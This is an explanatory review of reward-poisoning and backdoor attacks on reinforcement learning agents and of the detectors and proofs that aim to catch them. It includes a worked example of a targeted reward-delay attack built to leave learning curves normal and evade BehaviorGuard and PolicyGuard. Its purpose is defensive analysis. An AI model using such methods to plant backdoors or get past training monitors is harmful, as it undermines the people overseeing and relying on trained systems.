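Researchers can train a learner to find a rule for handling false rewards instead of designing one themselves. Sasnauskas, Yalın and Radanović (2026), in *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks*, do this with a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models. They first train it on many tasks. On a new task, its weights stay fixed and it learns from its context, a record of its own states, actions and rewards. An attacker who poisons those rewards can mislead it even though its training was clean.

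In one attack model, each reward has a fixed probability of coming from the attacker rather than the environment. The attacker tries to reduce the learner's true return but is penalized if its false rewards differ too much from the real ones. During an extra stage of training, a separate attacker learns to disrupt each task while a transformer learns to predict the best action from a record that includes the poisoned rewards. This stage requires a source that can supply the best action in the training tasks.

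Sasnauskas and colleagues report that the method significantly outperformed existing algorithms, including robust ones, on bandit problems with a learned attacker. They also report that it carried over to problems with several states and to attackers that adapt to the learner's past behaviour.

The simplest attackers in the bandit experiments add a fixed amount to each action's reward, which is very different from delaying it. An adaptive attacker can read earlier interactions and could in principle output an old reward, but only on the steps it controls. There is no particular reason to expect a transformer trained against these attackers to work well when almost every reward is late.

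The same approach could produce a better defence if the attackers used in training delayed rewards. In the one-state problem, a record of actions A, A, B, A and rewards 0, 1, 1, 0 is enough to suggest that each reward belongs to the previous action. A transformer given the record in order might learn to spot such patterns and assign the rewards correctly. An ordinary Q-learning agent cannot do this because it treats each transition separately.

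Language models trained by reinforcement learning often get one score for a whole response. If each score arrived one response late, each response would be credited with the previous one's score, often for a different prompt. The average score would still look normal. Sasnauskas and colleagues cite a finding by Cheng and colleagues (2024) that pretraining a transformer with noisy labels makes it more robust to that type of noise. Such training might help with occasional errors, but probably not if nearly every score belonged to another response. Rescoring a sample of responses with a trusted scorer would be a more direct check.

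### The assumptions side by side

A "yes" in the table means the method relies on the assumption in the column heading. The last column gives the probable result against an attacker who delays most rewards, and all its entries are inferences.

| Method | Unusual values or records | Small share of false rewards | Small or limited changes | Probable result against a delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation Forest and Local Outlier Factor, as Lobo and colleagues used them | Yes | Yes | No | Miss it if wrong combinations are common or the detector sees only rewards. |
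| Variance ratio of Bouhaddi and Adi | Yes, in the variance across environments | Yes, since some environments must stay clean | No | Misses it if the delay affects all environments equally. |
| Reference model, as in the tests by Hu and colleagues, adapted to rewards | Yes, relative to its predictions | No | No | Catches it if clean data exist and successive rewards differ enough. |
| TRIM with the same reference | Yes, relative to its predictions | Yes | No | Restores part of the action gap in some tasks but may discard every nonzero reward in others. |
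| Worst-case defence of Banihashem and colleagues | No | No | Yes, the smallest change that works | Its guarantee no longer holds. |
| Trimmed mean of Maity and Mitra | Yes, for large errors | Yes | No | Cannot separate the actions in the one-state problem. |
| Adversarial training of Sasnauskas and colleagues | No | Yes | Yes, through a penalty | Unclear; training against delays might help. |

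## What if the poisoned agent's learning curve looks normal?

A normal learning curve does not rule out tampering. In a backdoor attack, the attacker teaches the agent a behaviour that appears only when the agent observes a trigger, such as a small patch in the corner of the screen. Ordinary test episodes contain no trigger, so the agent scores about as well as it would have without the attack. A carefully targeted reward delay could in principle leave a normal curve too, but nobody has demonstrated this.

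The published backdoor attacks do more than delay rewards. They alter the agent's observations, recorded actions, reward values or training simulator. They still show how badly an agent with good returns can fail, and the detectors researchers have built for them might also work on an agent with delayed rewards.

### Good scores until the trigger appears

In *TrojDRL*, Kiourti, Wardega and colleagues (2019) presented what they believed were the first backdoor attacks on deep reinforcement learning agents. Their attacker sits between the agent and its environment, adds a patch to a few of the training images and changes the corresponding rewards. The agent learns to respond to the patch with one chosen action in the targeted version, or with random actions in the untargeted version.

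The targeted attacks needed as few as 20,000 altered states out of 80 million, or 0.025%, so even the training return would hardly change. The attacked agents played six Atari games at a normal level until the patch appeared. The table shows the average number of steps Breakout agents lasted before losing a life.

| Breakout agent | Without the trigger | With the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Not attacked | 613 | 723 |
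| Targeted attack | 660 | 24 |
| Targeted attack by an attacker who cannot change the agent's actions | 621 | 26 |
| Untargeted attack | 741 | 20 |

Without the trigger, the attacked agents lasted slightly longer than the healthy one, but the standard deviations ranged from 364 to 549 steps, so these differences mean little. *BehaviorGuard* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) later reported that when the trigger was present, the average return of agents with TrojDRL backdoors fell from 445 to 33 in Breakout and from 16.9 to 2.1 in Pong.

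Kiourti and colleagues also tried activation clustering, a detector from image classification. It groups training examples by the network's internal responses, in the hope that the poisoned examples will form their own group. Instead, they were grouped with clean examples, probably because there were so few of them. This happened even when 10% of the examples were poisoned.

*Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (Rathbun, Oprea and Amato, 2024) points out that TrojDRL and its early successors may need rewards that the task could never produce. In the game Q*bert, where rewards run from 0 to 1, the poisoned rewards went as high as 6 and as low as −5. A rule that flags any reward outside the real range would catch them without false alarms. Many training programs also clip rewards to a fixed range, which can make the attacks fail.

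Rathbun and colleagues therefore designed an attack that stays within the range. It edits the agent's stored experience so that the attacker's chosen action seems to have led to good results when the trigger was present. They report that in several environments the agent took the chosen action 100% of the time when the trigger was present, with little effect on its performance in the intended task. Their summary for non-specialists gives the example of a robot that accelerates, whatever the consequences, when its camera detects a certain QR code.

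An attack is called stealthy if the poisoned agent's expected return from normal states stays close to a clean agent's. Stealth is one of the attacker's explicit goals, so a successful attack should produce a normal evaluation curve.

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing Vulnerabilities in RL*, planted a backdoor by poisoning rewards, which makes their attack the closest of these to a reward delay. They tested it on simulated walking robots:

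| Task | Fall in return without the trigger | Largest fall in return with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2.18% | 82.31% |
| Walker2D | 4.59% | 71.27% |

The drops without the trigger would be hard to distinguish from chance. If healthy runs vary between seeds by 7% of the mean, as in the drone experiment in *GzDRL*, a supervisor would need about 165 healthy and 165 attacked runs to confirm the 2.18% drop, and about 37 of each to confirm the 4.59% drop, by the formula given earlier for the number of seeds.

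Rathbun, Lin and colleagues (2026) went further in *Beware Untrusted Simulators* with an attack called Daze. A malicious developer publishes a simulator that other people use to train agents. These users compute the rewards with their own code, so the attacker can neither see nor change them. When the trigger is present, the simulator changes what happens after the agent acts, so that the honest rewards favour the attacker's chosen action.

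Rathbun, Lin and colleagues prove that an agent which learns the altered task perfectly will both obey the trigger and perform well without it. The proof assumes that acting at random is never the best policy. They report that Daze did as well as or better than earlier attacks in experiments on Atari games and simulated robots. They also transferred a backdoor to a real wheeled robot, which crossed an intersection safely in normal conditions but accelerated into a collision when the trigger appeared.

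Daze would pass the strongest reward checks described earlier, because each reward has the right identifier and matches the value recomputed from the recorded states. The supervisor would have to examine the simulator or the trained agent instead.

### Three detectors for a finished agent

Three detectors published in 2026 examine an agent's behaviour after training. They do not use the rewards or updates from training, so they could not raise an alarm while an attacker was delaying rewards. They differ in what they look for and the access they need.

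| Detector | What it looks for | What the supervisor needs |
|---|---|---|
| BehaviorGuard | Action probabilities that differ from those in clean runs | The agent's action probabilities and a set of clean runs |
| PolicyGuard | States and actions unlike those in the agent's normal behaviour | The agent's states and actions, and a clean environment to run it in |
| Plan2Cleanse | Inputs that make the agent's reward collapse | The ability to query the agent, and a simulator |

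Yu and colleagues built BehaviorGuard on the idea that a backdoor shifts an agent's action probabilities slightly even when no trigger is present. The detector gives each step a drift score:

drift = ½ × Σ ((p − μ) / σ)²

Here p is the probability the agent currently assigns to an action, μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of that probability in clean runs, and the sum is over the actions. Suppose two actions have mean probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, both with a standard deviation of 0.1. If the agent now assigns them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, each is two standard deviations from its mean, so the drift is ½ × (2² + 2²) = 4.

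BehaviorGuard combines the average drift over a run with the share of steps whose drift is rare. It flags the run if the result is higher than in 95% of clean runs. In four Atari games, its AUROC was above 0.90.

After five high drift scores in a row, BehaviorGuard can also intervene, half the time replacing the agent's action with the most common action at the same time step in clean runs. In Breakout, this raised the average return with the trigger present from 33 to 518. It worked less consistently against untargeted attacks. Yu and colleagues note that the clean baseline may need recalibration when conditions change, and they have not yet tested an attacker who deliberately keeps the drift low.

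*PolicyGuard* (Guo and Huang, 2026) uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives an uncertainty with each prediction. Guo and Huang fit the model to 20,000 episodes of normal behaviour, each up to 200 steps long, to predict an episode's final reward. The uncertainty is low for inputs similar to the training examples and high for unfamiliar ones, so it should rise when the agent later behaves abnormally.

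The model needs a whole episode, but a supervisor wants an answer before the episode ends. PolicyGuard therefore joins the steps so far to the endings of many recorded episodes and computes the uncertainty at the current step for each combination. It then averages the middle half of the results.

PolicyGuard's average AUROC was 0.856 in three Atari games where the trigger was a patch, and 0.859 in four two-player games where the trigger was the opponent's moves. STRIP, an older detector, reached 0.900 on the patches, but it needs the agent's action probabilities. Guo and Huang also tested PolicyGuard on the inception attack. In Pong, it flagged 75% of the backdoor steps and 10% of the normal ones. If the trigger were present on 1% of steps, about 7% of the flagged steps would contain it.

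Attackers who know about PolicyGuard can try to choose actions that keep the uncertainty low. In two of the two-player games, this prevented the backdoor from forming until the attackers poisoned more than 40% of the data. Above that level, the agent played much worse without the trigger and the uncertainty rose again.

*Plan2Cleanse* (Chen, Chin and colleagues, 2026) searches for the trigger instead of waiting for it to appear. It uses Monte Carlo tree search, a planning method best known from game-playing programs, to try sequences of inputs in a simulator and concentrate on those that lower the agent's reward the most. The supervisor then replays the worst sequences to check that they reliably cause the failure.

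PolicyCleanse, an earlier method, trains a second agent to look for triggers. PolicyCleanse ran this search with 500 seeds, allowing up to 1,000 episodes for each, and counted how often it found a working trigger.

| Task | Plan2Cleanse | PolicyCleanse |
|---|---|---|
| Two-player race, humanoid robots | 99.7% | 60.9% |
| Two-player race, four-legged robots | 94.6% | 59.5% |
| Mobile network, backdoor that rarely responds to its trigger | 73.5% | 12.1% |

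The search found no triggers in agents without a backdoor. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the search can still miss rare triggers because it cannot try every sequence. Trying random inputs revealed a trigger for the four-legged robot 58.6% of the time, so that backdoor was not especially well hidden.

An attacker can plant a backdoor without poisoning the training environment. Chen and colleagues describe two such attacks by Vyas and colleagues (2025). One tampers with the rollout buffer, a temporary store of the agent's experience. The other changes the weights of a trained network directly and needs no data. Defences that assume the training environment was poisoned may miss both. The attack on the trained weights leaves no trace in the learning curve or the reward log, because training is already over.

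A normal learning curve is less of a problem for detectors that examine a finished agent. Guo and Huang tested a backdoor that was a separate rule, not trained into the network, that took control when the trigger appeared. Four older detectors did no better than guessing on it, while PolicyGuard had an AUROC of 0.868 in the Atari games and 0.878 in the two-player games.

### Could a targeted delay leave the curve normal?

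Sarkar and colleagues tested targeted attacks but reported no returns for those runs, so their results do not show whether the learning curve would look normal. Their attacker also had no reason to keep the agent playing well outside the target states, where the fixed rule's random rewards would probably ruin its play.

To stay hidden, an attacker would have to leave most rewards almost untouched. The attack's trigger would have to be something that already occurs in the task, because a delay attacker cannot change what the agent observes, for example by adding a patch to the screen.

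The following example, with invented rewards, shows that such an attack is possible in a simple case. A robot chooses at every step whether to carry on or slow down. A warning light is on for 1% of steps, and the robot's actions do not affect when it comes on.

| Warning light | Reward for carrying on | Reward for slowing down |
|---|---|---|
| Off | 2 | 0 |
| On | 0 | 1 |

Suppose the attacker always has a recent reward of 2 stored. When the robot carries on despite the light, the attacker gives the learner the 2 and stores the 0 that the robot earned. At a later step that earns 2, it gives the learner the 0 and stores the new 2. All other rewards reach the learner with their correct values.

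When the light is on, the learner now receives an average reward of about 2 for carrying on and 1 for slowing down, so it learns to ignore the light. When the light is off, carrying on still appears to earn about 1.98 and slowing down 0, so the robot behaves correctly on those steps, which make up 99% of the total.

In 100 test steps, a healthy robot earns 99 × 2 + 1 = 199 and the attacked robot earns 198. If healthy runs again varied by 7% between seeds, a supervisor would need about 3,100 runs in each group to confirm the difference. Comparing the training return with the evaluation return would not help either, because the attacker discards no rewards and both returns are accurate.

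The attack would do more damage if the light came on more often after training. With the light on for 30% of steps, a healthy robot would earn 170 per 100 steps and the attacked one 140, a loss of about 18%. The attack could also be serious if ignoring the light were more dangerous than the designer's reward reflects.

But the attacker could not hide a mistake that loses a lot of reward. Suppose carrying on with the light on destroyed the robot and ended the episode. With γ = 0.99, the robot would lose future rewards worth up to 2 × 0.99 / 0.01 = 198. The attacker can raise the recorded reward for that action by only 2, so the agent would still learn to slow down.

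Rathbun and colleagues use a similar example to prove that an attacker who changes rewards only within their real range cannot always plant a backdoor. Their attacker doesn't change rewards in normal states, whereas a delay attacker could also misplace the rewards that follow. But to hide a loss of 198, a delay attacker would probably have to disrupt so much of the training that the returns would fall.

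The attack also requires a suitable reward in the store at the right time. In Pong, a store limited to 8 steps would usually contain only zeros. If the robot used a DQN, the false rewards could also affect its behaviour in similar states, so it might ignore other signals and its return would drop.

Checking the rewards could expose the attack even if the returns looked normal. About 1.9% of the logged values would be wrong, so recomputing about 160 at random would give a 95% chance of finding at least one incorrect value. A single recomputation would be enough if the supervisor checked a step on which the robot ignored the light. An identifier check would catch the attack even sooner, because the attacker has to keep replacing the reward in its store with a newer one.

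### Would the trigger detectors notice?

Nobody appears to have tested BehaviorGuard, PolicyGuard or Plan2Cleanse on an agent trained with delayed rewards. An untargeted delay makes the agent play badly everywhere, so the supervisor would notice the problem without a trigger detector. The robot that ignores the warning light is a more useful test case because it behaves badly only in certain states.

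PolicyGuard would probably miss the attack. It learns what is normal from the suspect agent's own behaviour in a clean environment, and this robot ignores the light there too. In 20,000 episodes of 200 steps, the light would be on for about 40,000 steps, and the robot would carry on in nearly all of them, so the model would learn to predict that behaviour with high confidence. If the light never came on in the clean environment, PolicyGuard might raise an alarm when the light first came on later, but it might do the same for a healthy robot in an unfamiliar state.

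BehaviorGuard might even rate the attacked robot as more normal than a healthy one. Its drift score compares each action's probability with an average over all states, whatever state the agent is in. Suppose the healthy robot gives its preferred action a probability of 0.95. Its probability of carrying on is then 0.95 on most steps and 0.05 when the light is on, with a mean of 0.941 and a standard deviation of about 0.09. The probability of slowing down has the same standard deviation.

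| Robot | Drift with the light off | Drift with the light on | Average drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 0.01 | 99 | 1 |
| Attacked | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The attacked robot always takes the usual action, so its drift is always tiny. The single-agent version of BehaviorGuard flags only unusually high scores, so it would miss this robot. Yu and colleagues found that backdoors in two-player games made the drift scores unusually concentrated, so a detector that also flagged unusually low variation might do better. It would be simpler to compare the robots' actions separately for steps with the light on and off, but the supervisor would have to know that the light mattered.

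Plan2Cleanse has the best chance of detecting the attack, because it searches for bad outcomes whether or not the agent behaves unusually. If the supervisor let the search control the light in the simulator, the search could keep the light on, and the reward would drop from 2 per step to 0. A healthy robot's reward would also fall, from 2 to 1, so the supervisor would need a healthy robot for comparison or a rule that defines ignoring the light as a failure. Chen and colleagues allow such rules in place of the reward.

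Even a successful search would not reveal why the robot ignores the light. A robot that had rarely seen the light during training, or whose programmer had entered the wrong reward for it, could behave the same way. To find the cause, the supervisor would have to use the training log to recompute the rewards for the steps when the light was on.

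## What has been proved about detecting a tampered training signal?

An agent that learned good Q-values before an attack can detect some kinds of false feedback by watching its TD errors. *Fundamental Limits of Man-in-the-Middle Attack Detection in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Rani and Franceschetti, 2026) proves this for an attacker who fakes the agent's states. Much of the reasoning also applies to delayed rewards, but only if the delay begins after the agent has learned.

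Other theorems concern whether reward poisoning can succeed, noticed or not. They depend on how much the attacker changes the rewards' values, which poorly predicts the effect of a delay. The applications to delays below are original calculations.

### Faked states and a check on TD errors

Rani and Franceschetti study an agent that controls a machine over a network. The attacker first listens in and builds a model of how the machine moves from state to state. It then takes control of the machine and sends the agent false states drawn from that model. The agent sees a plausible history in which each reward fits the false next state.

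The agent has no model of the machine, only the Q-values from its earlier training. At each step it computes:

deviation = Q(s, a) − r − γ × max Q(s′, b)

This is the TD error with its sign reversed. The agent averages the deviations separately for each state-action pair, so that deviations from different pairs cannot cancel out. It ignores pairs it has rarely visited and raises an alarm if the absolute value of any remaining average exceeds (1 + γ) × ε̄.

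Here ε̄ is an upper estimate of the largest error in any Q-value. Even without an attack, errors in the Q-values can produce an average deviation of up to (1 + γ) × ε̄, because the current Q-value may be wrong by ε̄ and the discounted next one by γ × ε̄. A clean run should therefore not raise an alarm once the averages have settled.

An attack shifts the averages because the attacker's model is imperfect. Suppose an action earns no immediate reward and leads to a state worth 10 with probability 0.8 and to a worthless state otherwise, but the attacker's model uses 0.6 instead of 0.8. With γ = 0.9, the discounted value of the next state averages 7.2 in reality and 5.4 in the fake history, a drift of 1.8. If ε̄ is 0.3, the alarm threshold is 0.57. Errors in the Q-values could offset up to 0.57 of the drift, but the remaining drift of at least 1.23 would still exceed the threshold and trigger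 the alarm.

Rani and Franceschetti guarantee detection without false alarms, with high probability over a long enough run, if:

smallest drift of any state and action > 2 × (1 + γ) × ε̄

They call this the information advantage condition, because the agent's Q-values must be more accurate than the attacker's model. In the example, the right-hand side is 1.14. The condition uses the smallest drift because the agent may follow any policy, including one that visits only the states and actions the attacker models best.

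This makes the condition very strict. If an action always leads to the same next state, an attacker who has seen that transition once can model it perfectly, so the smallest drift is zero. The guarantee then no longer applies, even if the attacker models everything else badly. The alarm may still go off, because it responds to the largest average. Detection by this method is impossible only when the drift is too small everywhere the agent goes, as it would be for an attacker with a perfect model.

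### Attacks that start late or stop and start

The guarantee also holds if the attack begins after monitoring does. The earlier clean steps dilute the average, but their share shrinks towards zero as the attack continues. This can take a long time. In the example, if the Q-values are exact and the agent has already visited the pair 10,000 times when the attack begins, it would need about 4,600 more visits, all under attack, before the average passed 0.57. Restarting the averages periodically would shorten the wait but make each average noisier.

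If the attacker is active for only a fraction ν of the time, the drift shrinks by the same factor. The condition becomes:

ν × smallest drift > 2 × (1 + γ) × ε̄

In the example, ν must exceed about 0.63. At ν = 0.5 the drift is 0.9, and whether the alarm sounds depends on the errors in the Q-values. Halving those errors would lower the minimum ν to about 0.32, but would take roughly four times as much training.

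The proof applies ν to each state-action pair separately, so it assumes the attacked steps are spread evenly over the visits to each pair. An attacker active only in certain states would leave a larger drift there and none elsewhere.

### How much training does the agent need?

The attacker also learns. Rani and Franceschetti show that its drift shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of times it has watched a given action in a given state. To keep its advantage, the agent must train for a time proportional to:

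attacker's learning time × (1 + γ)² / (1 − γ)³

Doubling the time the attacker watches therefore doubles the training the agent needs. Raising the discount factor γ from 0.4 to 0.9 multiplies the required training by about 400.

Rani and Franceschetti claim that no detector can improve on this linear relationship. But their proof assumes that every detector needs the same information advantage as theirs, so it does not rule out a better detector that works differently.

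The method was tested on a simulated drunkard who walks along a line of 11 positions. The drunkard chooses to step left, step right or stay, and ends up in the intended position 60% of the time, one position off 30% of the time and two positions off 10% of the time. The reward is 5 at the centre and falls by 1 with each position away from it, to 0 at the ends.

The agent trained for five episodes of 1,000 steps, and the attacker watched one episode. The largest average deviation settled above the threshold in one run with the attack and stayed below it in one run without it. Rani and Franceschetti then ran 1,000 trials for each of many combinations of learning times. A straight line separated the combinations with high detection rates from those with low rates, as the theory predicts.

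The task is favourable because it has few states and a low γ of 0.4. The required training grows steeply as γ approaches 1, and deep reinforcement learning commonly uses values such as 0.99.

### Would a late reward raise the alarm?

A reward delay does not fit this attack model because the states are genuine and the environment responds normally. The drift defined by Rani and Franceschetti is therefore exactly zero, so their condition, read literally, can never hold for a delay.

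Their statistic can still detect one, because the reward is part of the deviation. When rewards arrive late, the average deviation for each state and action shifts by:

average reward earned − average reward logged

The same algebra guarantees an alarm if the absolute value of this shift exceeds 2 × (1 + γ) × ε̄ for at least one pair that the agent visits often.

In the one-state problem with a one-step delay, an agent that takes A on 90% of steps logs an average reward of 0.9 for each action, instead of 1 for A and 0 for B. The shift is 0.1 for A and −0.9 for B. With γ = 0, the alarm is certain if ε̄ is below 0.45. With γ = 0.9, ε̄ must be below about 0.24 for the alarm to be certain, although the Q-values are larger, at 10 and 9. An agent that never took B would show no shift.

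The check also works on the two-state problem, where a one-step delay leaves a log that passes every test of the Markov property. Taking L in state R earns 0 but is logged as 1, and taking R in state L earns 1 but is logged as 0. The delay shifts the logged reward by 1 in absolute value for these two state-action pairs and leaves the other two unchanged, so the condition for a delay should use the largest shift rather than the smallest.

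| Result for faked states | Does it carry over to a delay? |
|---|---|
| Without an attack, the averages settle within (1 + γ) × ε̄. | Yes. The attacker plays no part in it. |
| During an attack, the averages drift by an amount that depends on errors in the attacker's model. | No. The shift in average reward takes the place of this drift. |
| A late start does not change the long-run averages. | Yes, if the logged rewards settle to a stable average after the delay begins. |
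| An attack for a fraction ν of the time leaves ν times the drift. | Yes, if the delayed steps are spread evenly over the visits to each pair. |
| The agent's training time must grow with the attacker's learning time. | No. The attacker needs no model of the environment, so the required training depends on the shift in reward. |

Several of the theorems' assumptions would fail for a DQN playing Pong. The theorems require a known bound on the error of every Q-value and many visits to every relevant state-action pair. A DQN has no such bound, and it rarely encounters the same screen twice. Rani and Franceschetti leave neural networks to future work.

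For a pre-trained agent, the supervisor could still save a frozen copy of the network and compute deviations from it for groups of similar screens. The copy would play the same role as a reference model trained to predict rewards. It has to stay frozen because an agent that keeps learning from late rewards gradually adjusts its Q-values to fit them.

### If the rewards were late from the beginning

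The check depends on Q-values from before the attack. If the agent has only ever seen delayed rewards, its converged Q-values will agree with them, so the average deviations will be zero and the check will never raise an alarm.

In *Reinforcement Learning in Non-Markovian Environments*, Chandak, Shah and colleagues (2022) split each Q-learning update into the ordinary correction, random noise and an extra error that arises because the process is not Markov. Under a fixed behaviour policy in a stable process, the extra error averages to zero in the long run. They warn that it can fade more slowly than the errors in ordinary Q-learning, so a short run may look different.

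The supervisor could test whether the Q-values still agree with the late rewards by changing how much the agent explores. In the one-state problem with γ = 0, suppose the agent has learned a Q-value of 0.9 for both actions. If it then chose uniformly, the logged rewards for each action would average 0.5, which is 0.4 below the old Q-value. Changing exploration would not cause such a gap if the Q-values were correct and the problem were Markov, but a gap could also appear because the state leaves out relevant information.

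Some kinds of tampering cannot be detected from the log. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, prove this by pairing each possible world with its opposite. With rewards between 0 and 1, a state whose true reward is 0.8 in one world has a true reward of 0.2 in the other, and the corruption makes the agent observe the same number in both. Every history is then equally likely in the two worlds, but behaviour that scores well in one scores badly in the other. If rewards can be corrupted in any way, every agent's worst-case loss is at least half that of the worst possible agent.

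The attacker who logs a 0 after every A and a 1 after every B creates this ambiguity by delaying rewards, but only until its stored rewards run out. A delay attacker has less freedom than Everitt and colleagues allow, because it can release only rewards the agent has earned. To resolve the ambiguity, a supervisor who relies on the log must use that restriction or outside knowledge, such as trusted Q-values or labels on the rewards.

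### When can poisoning succeed at all?

In *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2020) asked how large an attacker's changes to rewards must be to control a Q-learning agent. The attacker can change each reward by up to Δ in either direction and wants the agent to take chosen actions in certain target states.

Changing every reward by Δ can move a Q-value by at most Δ / (1 − γ). To reverse a preference, the attacker can lower one Q-value and raise another, so together they can close a gap of twice that size. The agent therefore still learns the best policy if Δ is below:

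Δ₁ = (1 − γ) × smallest action gap / 2

A second threshold, Δ₂, uses the largest gap the attacker has to overcome in place of the smallest. Below it, the attacker cannot make the agent follow the whole target policy in the long run, though the agent may not settle on the best policy either. Above a third threshold, success is certain for an attacker who can choose the changes freely:

Δ₃ = (1 + γ) × largest gap to overcome / 2

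Zhang and colleagues illustrate the thresholds with a row of five states. Each move gives a reward of −0.1, and reaching the goal at the right-hand end gives a reward of 1. The attacker wants the agent to walk into the wall at the left-hand end. With γ = 0.9, Δ₁ and Δ₂ are both 0.0069, and Δ₃ is 0.132. The theorems do not determine what happens between 0.0069 and 0.132, but attacks with Δ = 0.1 succeeded in the experiments.

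They also compared attackers who watch the agent's Q-values with attackers who do not. In runs of 100,000 steps, a fixed attack with Δ = 0.2 left the Q-values off target for 9,430 steps on average, while an attack that adapted to the Q-values, with Δ = 1, left them off target for only about 30. As the row of states got longer, the time needed grew exponentially for fixed attacks but only linearly for adaptive ones. At Δ = 0.1, however, watching the agent gave no advantage.

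The lower threshold, Δ₁, applies to delays, since they also change the rewards logged at individual steps. But it cannot rule out an attacker who can swap the highest reward for the lowest. If rewards span a range W, no action gap can exceed W / (1 − γ), so Δ₁ is at most W / 2, while the swap changes a reward by W, at least twice the threshold. The result could still protect an agent from short delays in a task where rewards change very slowly.

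A delay can exceed the threshold and still fail. In the two-state problem with γ = 0.9, Δ₁ is 0.05 and a one-step delay changes some rewards by 1, yet the agent still learns to choose R. The guarantee of success above Δ₃ does not carry over to delays, because it applies to an attacker who can make any change within the limit, while a delay attacker must use the rewards in its store. A limit on the size of the changes therefore does not capture which action receives which reward, the most important factor in a delay.

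### A limit on the total change

*When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026) limits the attacker's total change to the rewards rather than each change. It studies linear Markov decision processes, in which rewards and transition probabilities are weighted sums of features of the state and action. A problem counts as attackable if the attacker can make the agent follow the target policy in nearly every episode while the total change grows more slowly than the number of episodes. The attack must work against any learner whose average shortfall from the best policy shrinks to zero.

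The test looks for false rewards that make the target action the best one in every state the target policy visits. The rewards for the target actions must stay the same, so that the attacker has nothing to change once the agent takes only those actions. A standard optimisation program finds the largest margin by which the target actions can beat the alternatives, and the problem is attackable exactly when that margin is positive.

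Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues tried the test on three control tasks, using linear approximations learned by a neural network. For each prediction, they collected 100 environments per task and attacked each for up to 20,000 episodes.

| Task | Predicted attackable: agent learned the target behaviour | Predicted robust: agent did not learn it |
|---|---|---|
| Half-Cheetah | 100% | 91% |
| MountainCar | 98% | 88% |
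| Pendulum | 97% | 93% |

The attack succeeded in 7% to 12% of the environments that the test had classified as robust. Separate approximations of the same task could also give different predictions, and the theorem does not guarantee that a prediction holds for the original task.

They recover Zhang and colleagues' upper threshold by limiting each change to Δ, which gives a lead of 2 × (Δ − Δ₃) / (1 + γ). In the row of five states, the lead is about −0.03 at Δ = 0.1, yet Zhang and colleagues' attacks succeeded there. The results need not conflict, because Zhang and colleagues counted the steps on which the agent's Q-values were off target, not the total change to the rewards.

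A problem that is robust in this sense offers little protection from a delay. In the one-state problem with uniform choice, a one-step delay changes half of all rewards by 1, so the total change grows in proportion to the number of steps. The theorem doesn't allow its attacker that much total change, but an attacker who controls the timing of rewards has no reason to keep the total low. An attackable problem also need not be vulnerable to delays, since the attacker's store may not contain the rewards it needs.

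### Why an infeasible attack may still be detectable

An attack is infeasible if it cannot achieve the attacker's goal, and detectable if it makes the data differ enough from clean data. The following cases show that neither property implies the other.

| | TD check raises an alarm | TD check raises no alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cannot reliably learn the best action | One-state problem with a one-step delay, checked against accurate earlier Q-values | The same problem with rewards late from the first training step |
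| Agent still learns the best action | Two-state problem with a one-step delay, checked against accurate earlier Q-values | Changes to reward values that are too small to alter the policy or exceed the alarm threshold |

How quickly a supervisor can detect an attack depends on how much information each step provides about whether the process has changed, not on the size of the changes. Russo and Proutiere (2021), in *Balancing detectability and performance of attacks on the control channel*, use a result from statistics to argue this for attacks on an agent's actions. In the one-state problem with fixed rewards, a delay can cause an obvious contradiction within a few steps. In the noisy version, where A earns a reward of 1 with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4, a delay changes a reward by at most the same amount. But if the agent chooses uniformly between A and B, and one false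 alarm is allowed per million steps, the best possible detector would need roughly 340 steps, even if it knew the clean rewards and the length of the delay.

An attacker who adapts to the supervisor's detector can try to keep its changes within the detector's margin of error. The TD check limits what this can achieve if the supervisor has accurate Q-values from before the attack. To avoid the alarm, the attacker must keep the shift in average reward within 2 × (1 + γ) × ε̄ for every pair that the agent visits often. With a table of Q-values and a fixed behaviour policy, a shift of that size cannot change the best action in the long run if:

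ε̄ < (1 − γ) × smallest action gap / [4 × (1 + γ)]

If the agent visits every state-action pair often enough, any delay must then either raise the alarm or leave the final policy unharmed. In the one-state problem, ε̄ would have to be below 0.25 with γ = 0, and below 0.013 with γ = 0.9 and Q-values of 9 and 10. The second bound requires far more precision than a supervisor could expect from a DQN.
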